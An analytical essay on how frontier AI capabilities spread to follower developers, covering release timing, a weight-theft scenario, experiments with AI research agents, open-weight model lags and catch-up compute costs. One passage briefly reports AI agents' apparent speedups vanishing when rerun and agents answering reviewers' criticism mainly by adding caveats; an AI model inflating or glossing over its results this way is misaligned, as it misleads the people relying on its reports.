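The single release closes the original 5-point gap, but the leader still gains 15 points a year on the follower. After four months, the follower is as far behind as it was before the release.

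When the leader releases its current model every four months, the gap grows to 5 points between releases and returns to zero at each one. At the leader's new pace, 5 points is a lag of only two months. If the follower needs two months to get each new model working, the gap varies between 5 and 10 points.

Holding each model back for four months is a strong defence at these speeds, because the leader gains 10 points in that time. The first model released this way would be useless to the follower, which already has one just as good. A leader that sells only its older models can therefore keep most of its lead if it is improving quickly. If it slowed to 15 points a year, it would gain only 5 points during the same delay.

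After a single release, the outcome depends on how fast each developer progresses on its own, which is mostly determined by the compute, data and methods it already had. If the leader keeps releasing models, the outcome depends on how often it shares them and how old they are. The follower can then stay close for years without getting better at developing models itself. If the leader stops sharing, the gap starts to grow at 15 points a year, just as it does after a single release.

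The arithmetic depends on the assumption that the shared model doesn't speed the follower up. If it raised the follower's pace from 15 points a year to 20, the gap a year after a single release would be 10 points instead of 15. To overtake the leader, the follower would have to improve faster than the leader, which could happen if it had more compute. If the follower gained 30 points a year and the leader 15, the follower would be 15 points ahead a year after a single release. Whitfill's argument works best for a follower like this, such as a large company with plenty of chips and a mediocre model.

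### Whether a shared model finds the leader's secrets

A shared model could speed the follower up by rediscovering methods that the leader has kept secret. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, offer a way to think about this. They compare the possible improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple but pick slowly. AI agents pick faster and more cheaply, but only up to a certain height. The apples left on the tree are

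$$\lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}$$

where λ is the share of apples the agents can reach, $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the amounts spent on humans and agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick. The second covers the high ones, which only humans can pick.

Cunningham and Shetty's equation can describe rivals that share a model, though they don't discuss that case. Suppose the leader's staff have found 60 percent of the improvements and the follower's staff 40 percent. Both rivals then run the same model until it finds no more improvements.

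| Share of improvements the model can reach | Leader ends with | Follower ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 70% |
| 80% | 92% | 88% |

The gap falls from 20 percentage points to 10 with a reach of 50 percent, and to 4 with a reach of 80 percent. The model has found every low apple for both developers, including those the leader had kept secret, so the leader's remaining advantage is only in high ones.

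Closing this smaller gap would take the follower's staff as much work as closing the original one would have. In the equation, clearing the low apples doesn't help anyone find the high ones faster. This may be too pessimistic, because real researchers can focus on where the agents have failed. Cunningham and Shetty mention that possibility and are unsure how much difference it would make.

How easily a follower can rediscover a secret probably depends on how cheaply it can test ideas. Cunningham and Shetty suggest, in what they call very heuristic diagrams, that agents will do well at improving prompts and the software around a model because tests are quick. They expect agents to do worse at pretraining, where testing a change at full scale is slow and expensive. If so, a follower could soon match the leader's agent software but remain behind on the methods for its largest training runs,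 and those methods are likely to be the most valuable.

The public competition to speed up NanoGPT's training has produced both kinds of improvement. Muon, a training method that came from human research, cut the training time by 21 percent. Two of the changes credited to AI systems cut it by about 1 percent each, one by replacing slow loops with faster library functions and the other by combining two operations on the chip. A shared model would probably have found these two small changes for anyone who asked. A developer that kept Muon secret might have stayed ahead for some time, at least of rivals relying on the AI agents of early 2026.

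The model also implies a limit on how much agent work is worth buying. Suppose agents can reach only the lower half of the apples, and find them ten times as fast per dollar as people do. A developer should then spend on agents until they have found eight ninths of the low apples, and spend the rest of its budget on people. This switching point doesn't depend on the size of the budget, as long as the budget is big enough to reach it. On any one problem, a follower that can afford to reach it gets nearly everything the leader gets from the same AI model.

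The same is true of every other recipient, which is unfortunate for the frontier. Suppose half of all the apples are low, and one developer's agents find 90 percent of those, or 45 percent of the whole tree. If ten developers each pay for a search of the same size and pool the results, they end up with just under 50 percent. Most of the extra money has gone on finding the same apples again. Cunningham and Shetty estimated, from evidence they admit is loose, that agents in March 2026 could improve an already well-optimised algorithm by about as much as a professional could in a week or a month (they give both figures). A second run by the same agent adds much less.

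Wide sharing may bring many developers to roughly the same level without advancing the frontier much. It would advance the frontier more if recipients worked on different problems or if their staff had different ideas. Agents that start from a better human design reach a better result, and Cunningham and Shetty note that in reality each human discovery also creates new opportunities for agents.

The race model implies that a single follower gets a jump when it receives the shared AI model, then returns to roughly its old pace. Another jump requires an AI model with a longer reach. The leader gets another jump each time it finishes a new AI model, while the follower has to wait for the next release or build its own.

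The exception is a tree with enough apples just above the agents' reach. If each doubling of the agents' ability leads to more than one further doubling in the next generation, improvement sustains itself without human help. One shared model would then be enough for anyone to start this process, if they had the compute to train each new generation. The equation leaves out the compute that experiments need, so it can't show how much faster a developer with more chips would improve its models.

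### Stolen weights in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a follower that obtains the leader's weights but has only half as much compute. The scenario is a detailed story presenting its authors' best guess about the future. Its numbers are informed judgements, and the authors thought events in 2027 could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster.

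In the story, the fictional American company OpenBrain has a model, Agent-2, that triples the company's pace of algorithmic progress. OpenBrain keeps the model in-house. In February 2027, China steals the weights for its leading company, DeepCent, which was about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. By August, DeepCent is using the stolen model and training it further, but progressing at only half OpenBrain's pace, "mainly due to the compute deficit". China has 10 percent of the world's AI compute, nearly all of it used by DeepCent, and OpenBrain has 20 percent.

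In the elasticity model, halving the compute of a laboratory where AI does most of the work also cuts its pace roughly in half. With the spending shares from that example, research effort falls to about 54 percent of its original level.

DeepCent's lag has fallen from six months to two, but OpenBrain now makes far more progress in a month than it did in 2026. In early 2026, OpenBrain's AI tools sped up algorithmic research by a factor of 1.5, so a six-month lag was equivalent to nine months of research without AI. The factor reaches 10 in June 2027 and 25 by August, so a two-month lag is equivalent to between 20 and 50 months. By this measure, DeepCent is further behind after the theft than before it, although it would presumably be even further behind without the stolen model.

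Spies also pass DeepCent the design of OpenBrain's next model, Agent-3, so the theft isn't a clean test of what weights alone are worth. The two companies have equal models only briefly, too. Within about a month of the theft, thousands of copies of Agent-2 have helped OpenBrain find the methods that go into Agent-3. DeepCent has the same model but fewer chips to run it on, and it first has to get the model running efficiently.

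OpenBrain also sells a weaker model, releasing Agent-3-mini in July at a tenth of Agent-3's price. Agent-3-mini is still better than a typical OpenBrain employee, so a rival with an account could get a lot of research out of it. *AI 2027* says in its summary that the public is already months behind the companies' internal models, and that a few months will mean a huge difference in capabilities once AI automates the research.

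A stolen model may also spread beyond the thief. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a variant of the story, DeepCent fine-tunes Agent-2 and plans to release it as Deep-1. Other developers could then use a version of OpenBrain's model that OpenBrain had not chosen to sell.

In the original story, OpenBrain's security improves, the United States tightens its chip controls, and DeepCent has to train its own models from August. The story projects that the gap will grow from there, as it does in the numerical race after a single release. China's leaders therefore consider stealing the weights again, and the hawks among them want to act against Taiwan, where most American AI chips are made.

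## Experiments with AI agents that do AI research

DeepCent, the follower in *AI 2027*, has a stolen model and half the leader's chips. Real groups outside the leading companies have had much less. Several took a model that anyone could buy or download and set it to work on AI research with a few thousand dollars or a few graphics chips (GPUs). Their results are the best available evidence of how much a capable model helps a group with few other resources.

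### A research question and six days

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could take a real research question to a finished paper. They found two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. One was about whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and adjusted by changing its weights. The other was about building an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables becomes less accurate on new data, but not when the data changes harmlessly.

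For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate credit for renting GPUs, its own computer and full web access. The original authors then graded its paper as they would a conference submission. They clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents did nearly all the engineering themselves. They read the literature, repaired broken GPU set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled what the human authors had tried early on, but the agents gave up on them after weak tests with small or artificial datasets. In the personality project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent tried a few possible warning signals, found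 that none worked well, and concluded that no such signal existed. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

A bigger budget probably wouldn't have helped. According to R&D World, the two projects used $1,130 and $1,235 of model time, or 38 and 41 percent of their budgets, although the agents could check their spending at any time. Kirgis and colleagues then repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. That paper had many of the same faults.

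These agents lacked judgement about which results were worth having. A follower with experienced researchers could supply that judgement and use the agents as engineers, while one with only the model and a lot of chips would have produced more experiments of the same kind.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on two AI-written papers. The graders knew an AI had written them and had already answered the questions in their own way. The original authors also spent far longer on the work and used many more GPU hours than the agents did. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for their view that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon, which could have affected how they read the agents' logs. But they spent over a hundred hours on those logs, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, and published the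 reviews for others to check.

Other AI-written papers have done better with reviewers. In 2025, one of three manuscripts by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes, and that conference reviewing is very noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

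Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because the company limits what the model can do in frontier AI research. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to what Anthropic's own staff can do with AI. It better reflects what paying outsiders, including most followers, could do in mid-2026.

### What more spending buys

Agents do better when a computer can score each attempt. METR (2026) had six models each make one run at the public competition to speed up NanoGPT's training. Each run could cost up to $10,000 over five days, including the model and as many as 32 GPUs. METR then compared the agents' progress with the cost of human work, which it estimated at $2,500 for each one percent of improvement.

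The comparison gives what METR calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which people would have made as much progress as the agent. The agent is the better buy for smaller budgets, and people are for larger ones.

Claude Opus 4.8 cut the training time by about 1.5 percent, for a horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 cut it by about 1 percent, for a horizon of $2,300. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, had horizons of zero because their apparent gains disappeared when METR reran the final programs. The competition's maintainer thought that about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth accepting.

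These horizons depend heavily on the price of human work, which METR estimated from interviews with two contributors and an AI's reading of the submitted code. Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 if people could find a one percent improvement for $1,000, and $14,400 if they needed $10,000. The speedup was small, and its size is much more certain than the horizon.

For the better models, each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount of progress, at least into the thousands of dollars. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling adds 0.2 percentage points. A leader that spends ten times as much as a follower gets 3.3 extra doublings, which puts it about 0.7 points ahead. Spending a hundred times as much puts it 1.3 points ahead. On a single problem, a large advantage in compute therefore produces a modest advantage in results. The leader can do better by spreading its money over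 many problems, provided it has many that suit the agents.

In most runs, 70 to 90 percent of the cost went to experiments and the rest to the model. METR thinks this was wasteful, since the agents had GPUs available all the time and used them freely. The two human contributors it interviewed had set 25 records between them, and each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs in total. One told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." That is encouraging for small groups, but NanoGPT trains in under two minutes, and trying out ideas for a frontier training run costs more.

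Agents may also be able to do better than METR's did. Kirgis and colleagues list a May 2026 experiment by the company Prime Intellect, in which a large automated search over NanoGPT's training settings beat its human baseline.

### Searching for better network designs

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system with a harder task than adjusting a training program. It designs new kinds of linear attention, a substitute for ordinary attention, the part of a Transformer that relates each word to the others. Doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation needed for ordinary attention but only doubles it for linear attention.

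In ASI-Arch, one AI agent proposes a neural network design and writes the code, drawing on notes from about 100 research papers and on earlier results. A second agent trains a small network with that design and tests it. A third compares the result with similar designs and records what seems to have made the difference, which the first agent uses for its next proposal.

The system ran 1,773 experiments on networks with 20 million weights, which took about 10,000 GPU hours. Testing the best designs in larger networks brought the total to about 20,000 GPU hours. At an assumed price of $2.50 per hour, that is $50,000, which many university laboratories could afford.

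Of the 1,773 designs, 1,350 beat DeltaNet, the human-designed baseline. The researchers tried about 150 of these in networks with 340 million weights and counted 105 as state of the art. They then trained five with 1.3 billion weights. The best averaged 52.0 percent on 14 tests, compared with 51.0 for DeltaNet and 51.4 for Mamba2, another human design.

The evaluation was not independent. The team trained the competing networks itself, and "state of the art" meant doing well in its own comparison of networks with 340 million weights. A language model's rating of each design made up a third of the score that guided the search. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), a paper with the same totals, makes the more cautious claim that the 105 designs "surpassed the DeltaNet baseline."

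On six tests that had played no part in the search, the five chosen designs beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.29 points, compared with 0.77 on the tests used during the search. Both differences are small enough for a single test to matter. Gated DeltaNet, a human-made successor to DeltaNet, scored below DeltaNet in the same comparison, and a drop of 6.6 points on one test accounts for almost half a point of its average. Xu and colleagues also repeated a shorter version of the search twice with another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with similar progress both times. This makes it less likely that the result came from a lucky run, although the same people designed the tests.

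The number of successful designs rose almost in proportion to the number of experiments, and Xu and colleagues conclude that more compute reliably brings more discoveries. If so, the developer with the most chips will discover the most. But in a race, the quality of the best design matters much more than the number of designs, because a network usually has one attention design, and a hundred designs that each beat the baseline by half a point don't add up to a gain of 50 points. About 78 percent of the successful designs found after the first 900 experiments were direct modifications of earlier ones, which suggests that much of the later compute went to testing variations.

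*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes a later search that tested only 63 candidates. The chosen design adds a second kind of memory to GDN2, a newer human design. The paper reports that this design beat the human designs it was compared with and remained effective at 1.3 billion weights. The two searches had different baselines and different ways of stopping, so the drop from 1,773 trials to 63 can't be attributed to better AI researchers alone. But if better models do need far fewer trials, a follower with few chips would gain the most from receiving a better model.

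### Editing a model's weights

Anyone who holds a model's weights can also have an AI change them directly. In an experiment in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3.5-27B edited its own weights and raised its mathematics score by 6.6 points, mainly by fixing a single bad habit.

The model often repeated itself until it reached the maximum answer length, which counted as a failure. In one set of practice problems with a short limit, 80.5 percent of answers hit the limit, but 96 percent of those that finished were right. The best edit raised one setting by 0.5 in every linear-attention layer. After that edit, fewer answers hit the limit because the model had become better at stopping, though it hadn't learned any new mathematics.

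The MIT group's edit, made with GPT-6 Astra, worked in much the same way. Astra traced a small model's endless repetition to one pattern in its internal activity and removed that pattern from two of the model's layers. This accounts for the large improvement on the 500-problem test. The Rio Times reports that Astra couldn't improve Gemma 3 270M, a tiny Google model that rarely repeats itself. Both studies show that an AI can find and repair an obvious fault in a model, but it is still unclear how much an AI can improve a model without one.

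A recipient also needs a good enough model. The 4- and 9-billion-weight versions of Qwen3.5 changed their own weights by adding random noise, and tried again when a test showed that this had made them worse. The 27-billion version compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers, and used the difference to decide what to change. Even this version overdid some repairs. When Fan and colleagues gave it a copy of itself with one small block of weights overwritten, it identified the damaged part and raised accuracy from zero to 33 percent, but it also altered 19 other parts. With only its change to the damaged part, accuracy would have been 55 percent, close to the intact model's 58.5 percent.

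Faster tests seem to have helped. In one session, the model tested itself on full-length answers, which was slow. It ran itself only seven times, based its edit on a single pair of answers, and withdrew the edit. In the other, with a shorter limit on answer length, it used all 20 of its permitted runs, based its edit on 40 answers, and gained 1.1 points on new problems. These were only two sessions, but both used the same model.

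Those sessions all started from the original weights, but in *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) let the edits build up. In each generation, the newer Qwen3.8-27B made eight attempts to edit itself on a machine with eight GPUs. Zhang and Li kept the edit that did best on 500 hidden problems, and the edited model then wrote the next round of edits.

After five generations, accuracy on a separate set of 500 problems had risen from 76.30 to 77.75 percent. With four answers per problem, that is 29 more correct answers out of 2,000. On the problems used to choose the edits, the successive gains were 1.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.7 and 0 points. Some gains built on earlier ones, but they did not tend to get larger, as they would have to in a self-sustaining acceleration. The experiment was a single run in which the network's size and training data stayed the same, so it is weak evidence about what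 happens when AI helps build a new model.

### Whether an improvement survives a change of model

An edit to a particular model's weights may be useless once a better model comes out. A follower that relies on shared models therefore has reason to prefer improvements it can keep, which might include changes to the software around the model.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues published in May 2025, is a coding agent that modifies its own program. Each new version has to pass coding tests. The system keeps an archive of versions, any of which can become the starting point for another change. The underlying model stays the same, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that some parts of the search process do too.

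To find out whether the improvements depended on the model, the team swapped other models into an agent developed with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The improved software also raised the scores of o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tests covered ordinary programming, so they are only indirect evidence about AI research. But they suggest that a follower can improve its agents with this year's shared model and keep much of the benefit when it gets next year's model.

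If the follower publishes the software, the leader benefits in the same way and can run it with a model the follower doesn't have. The leader may be able to use network designs too. Xu and colleagues report that ideas from their search also improved three other families of networks. If the model is widely shared, the leader could then use the work of many outside researchers, as long as they publish it.

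However, the maintainer of the NanoGPT competition told METR that the agents were "mostly fiddling with knobs", and that such changes are less useful for other models. Improving agent software also seems much harder when no automatic test can show what works. After their pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the software for their research agents. It made broad changes based on a single example, and none seemed to solve the main problems.

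### A trial with unequal compute

None of these experiments gave competing teams the same model but different amounts of compute, which is the comparison that matters most for a follower with fewer chips. METR's spending curves come closest, but they show each agent working alone and combine the cost of running the model with the cost of its experiments.

A direct test could use the NanoGPT competition or another problem where progress is easy to measure. Researchers would randomly assign each team an older or a newer model, and a small or a large budget for experiments. All teams would have the same starting code, time and amount of model use. A team with the older model and the small budget would represent a follower before the leader shares anything, and a team with the newer model and the small budget would represent the same follower afterwards. A team with the newer model and the large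 budget would represent the leader.

The table gives two sets of invented results. Each figure is the improvement a team finds in a month.

| Model and budget for experiments | If thinking can replace experiments | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, small budget | 2% | 2% |
| Newer model, small budget | 6% | 2.2% |
| Older model, large budget | 8% | 8% |
| Newer model, large budget | 12% | 16% |

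If thinking can replace experiments, sharing the newer model triples the follower's progress and cuts the leader's advantage from sixfold to twofold. If it can't, the follower hardly benefits, and the leader still makes more than seven times as much progress as the follower. Whitfill and Wu made two estimates from company spending, and each supports a different one of these cases. A trial could help researchers decide between them without guessing how much compute each company used for research.

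The experiments needn't be very expensive. With budgets of $1,000 and $10,000 and ten teams for each combination, they would cost $220,000, plus the cost of running the models and paying any human staff. Ten teams might be too few, though, since the improvements METR measured were so small that random variation between training runs could hide the differences.

A small problem like NanoGPT also leaves out the need to test ideas at scale, which is what most favours large developers. The researchers would have to try each team's best method in a much larger training run and see whether the ranking changed. They could also let half the teams read each other's results every week. If the teams with small budgets caught up only when they could read the others' results, most of the benefit would come from shared findings, and a follower would gain more from the leader's research notes than from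 its model.

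## Measurements of how fast capabilities spread

Until someone runs such a trial, the history of model releases is the broadest evidence on how followers fare. Release dates show how long followers took to match each level of capability, and estimates of their training compute show roughly how much computation they used.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI calculates how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier on each day. It takes the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far and finds the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The lag is the time since that date. From January to late May 2026, it averaged four months. Epoch AI had put it at three months in an earlier study covering January 2023 to October 2025.

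These averages depend on what "clearly better" means. ECI scores are uncertain, so Epoch recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. An open-weight model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. Under a stricter rule that required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the 2026 lag would be six months instead of four.

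The average gap of 8 ECI points fits the longer lag better, because it is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so Kimi was at least five months behind by raw score. It was about 6 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro, which had already scored 157.7, and the gap to the leading model grew to about 8 points three days later, when GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4.

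Epoch AI finds a longer lag when it compares countries. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The best open-weight models now come mostly from China, but the American company Meta released some of the best in 2023 and 2024, which partly explains why the average lag for open-weight models is shorter.

Epoch thinks its four-month figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. The index also leaves out models without enough public results, including any that a company keeps to itself. If a laboratory's staff use a model for three months before customers get it, a follower that matches it four months after release is seven months behind the staff.

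Researchers also can't measure the lag for the newest capabilities, because followers haven't matched them yet. A four-month average includes only gaps that have already closed, and the next gap could take much longer to close.

### Lags on particular skills

The lag is often longer on specific skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, compares models on hacking. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

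AISI also gave each model ten runs at a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

AI research is more like the long attack than the short tasks, because a researcher has to sustain a plan over many experiments. The seven-month lag may therefore be the better guide, although it comes from a small set of simulations. AISI couldn't tell whether the models stalled because a step was too hard or because they couldn't sustain a long plan. Difficulty sustaining a plan would also hold back a model doing research.

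Across its tests, AISI found open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But the comparison only extends to the frontier as of February 2026. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, and AISI doesn't claim that open-weight models will match them as quickly. CAISI, AISI's US government counterpart, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes later tested Kimi K3, and The Decoder reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

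Newer estimates are close to the top of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months on hacking in October 2026, when GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. In September, Epoch also found a lag of about 7 months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

Open-weight models can make up for some of the lag by being cheap. AISI estimates that one long run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. A follower with a fixed budget could therefore run far more copies of V4-Pro, which helps if the work divides into tasks that V4-Pro can do reliably.

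There is little evidence on how quickly AI research capabilities spread. The closest thing to a direct measurement uses WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on it. DeepSeek-R1 was released four months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but didn't fully match it. These results are old, and WeirdML doesn't test whether a model can choose a worthwhile research question.

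A small lag on benchmarks can also hide a large difference in usefulness. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. The claim about R1 is surely exaggerated. But if it is roughly right, open-weight models became good at engineering only in mid-2026, though they had been within a few months of the frontier on the ECI for years.

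### What it costs to reach an old level

Followers catch up partly because reaching a fixed level of capability takes less training compute each year. The catch-up rate is the factor by which the compute needed falls each year. Estimates range from about 3 to 60.

The low figure comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and others, which covers 2012 to 2023 and focuses on pretraining. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which describes the method behind the ECI, get about 6 from benchmark scores. They write a model's capability, C, as

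$$C = k \ln F + b$$

where F is training compute, k is how strongly capability responds to compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compare models of different sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe. Three generations of its Llama models give an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The catch-up rate is then $e^{0.297/0.168}$, or about 6.

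The result is very sensitive to k, because the less compute contributes, the more of the improvement must have come from better methods. The Llama 2 models give a rate of 4, and the Llama 3.1 models give a rate of 20. With statistical error included, the range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 differs so much from the others, and they trust its result less.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it picks out the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them, and fits a line through them to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. The weighted average across levels is a fall of about 60× per year, and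 the median is 16×. The author guessed that the rate for the following year would be 20×, with an 80 percent chance that it would be between 2× and 200×.

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The 2024 estimate mostly leaves out later stages of training, which have improved quickly, while MIRI includes them. But a model that has learned to reason at length may need less training compute and more inference compute, so counting only training compute overstates the saving. Followers can also train on a leader's answers, which cuts their costs without improving anyone's algorithms. Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their data for a similar reason.

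Several estimates put algorithmic progress at roughly three- or fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three: Epoch's estimate that the compute needed halves every eight months, Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, and a threefold estimate based on the prices of open models, with the effect of cheaper hardware removed. These estimates measure different things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI says that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also thinks better data may account for most of the progress, in which case a follower that knows the leader's algorithms would still lack much of what produced it.

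Suppose a training run costs the leader $100 million. The table shows what a follower would pay to reach the same level two years later if chip prices did not change.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost two years later |
|---|---|
| 3 times | $11 million |
| 6 times | $2.8 million |
| 20 times | $250,000 |
| 60 times | $28,000 |

The follower is probably a company with investors at the lowest rate, but could be a graduate student with a grant at the highest. The table covers only the final run, and a follower also has to pay for the experiments that come before it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), two Chinese developers well behind the frontier, still spend much more on experiments than on final runs. So a follower whose final run cost $28,000 would need more than that in total.

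Epoch's estimates of training compute allow a rough check of Ho and colleagues' central estimate. GPT-4 took about $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, took $3.3 \times 10^{24}$, about a sixth as much, and scored 7 ECI points higher. Earlier, a tenfold increase in training compute added about 15 ECI points, so a 7-point gain is equivalent to using about three times as much compute. Combining the two factors, DeepSeek used compute about 19 times as efficiently, an improvement of roughly fivefold a year. This is close to the central estimate, but the comparison covers only one pair of models, and a model trained with less compute than V3 may also have matched GPT-4.

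Other pairs of models imply implausibly fast progress. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, trained with about $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, scored 142.0 in February 2025. Three months later, an updated DeepSeek-R1 scored 142.2 with $4.0 \times 10^{24}$ operations, about one-eighth as many. At that pace, the compute needed to reach a given score would fall several thousandfold a year. More likely, DeepSeek was already using training compute more efficiently than Anthropic in February. Including pairs like this in an estimate of the catch-up rate counts a difference between companies as progress over time.

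### How GPT-3 spread

Before 2023, capabilities spread slowly. OpenAI described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, in May 2020 and later sold access to it. Several companies trained private models of similar size in 2021. Outside researchers could not get the weights of a model this large until May 2022, when Meta shared OPT-175B. BLOOM, which a large international collaboration trained on a French public supercomputer, followed in July.

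Epoch AI estimates that training took $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations for GPT-3, $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ for BLOOM and $4.3 \times 10^{23}$ for OPT-175B, so neither of the later models needed less computation than the original. At a catch-up rate of 3, the requirement should have fallen by a factor of nine in two years. Researchers showed in 2022 that models like GPT-3 were far too large for their training data, so the saving was possible in principle, but both projects had chosen their designs by then. A catch-up rate describes the best methods available at the later date, so a follower that copies the leader's old design does not get the reduction.

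Ben Cottier examined how these models came about in *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022), a series of case studies for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Developers rarely copied a model exactly. They mostly did what Cottier calls incremental research, changing parts of the published method and training at a similar scale. He concluded that the main obstacle was getting enough compute, followed by the expertise needed to train a model across a very large number of chips. Free training software and donated compute helped. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to reproduce GPT-3, had both, but its largest model by early 2022 had only 20 billion weights.

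OpenAI had published GPT-3's design in some detail, so secrecy can't explain most of the two-year delay. AI systems that do research would now ease the shortage of engineering skill that Cottier found, but not the shortage of chips. Kirgis and colleagues' agents repaired broken GPU set-ups without help, which is a small version of the engineering that held back developers trying to match GPT-3.

### How reasoning models spread

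OpenAI revealed much less about o1 than it had about GPT-3, yet other laboratories caught up much faster. It released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek published R1, with its weights, in January 2025. Epoch AI says that several laboratories produced reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. It estimates that training R1 took $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations and that training o1 took ten times as many. The o1 figure is speculative because it assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that the added training took relatively little compute.

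Developers that wanted to match o1 started from a much better position than those that wanted to match GPT-3 in 2020. They could add a new stage of training to a model they already had, whereas matching GPT-3 meant paying for a pretraining run of the same size. DeepSeek, for example, had just finished V3. By then, the followers also had experienced staff and far more chips. The new stage was also still cheap, as Amodei argued, because nobody had scaled it up.

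Followers also benefited from knowing that the method worked. Once a leader has shown that an approach works, a follower can focus all its experiments on it. Epoch gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information. Selling access to a model also shows followers that its method works, even if the seller hides the model's reasoning.

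R1's open weights then made reasoning even easier to reproduce, because anyone could distil the model (train another model on its outputs). Epoch notes that about 4 billion tokens (fragments of text) are enough for this, far fewer than pretraining uses. On a hard mathematics contest, R1 scored 79.8 percent, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent.

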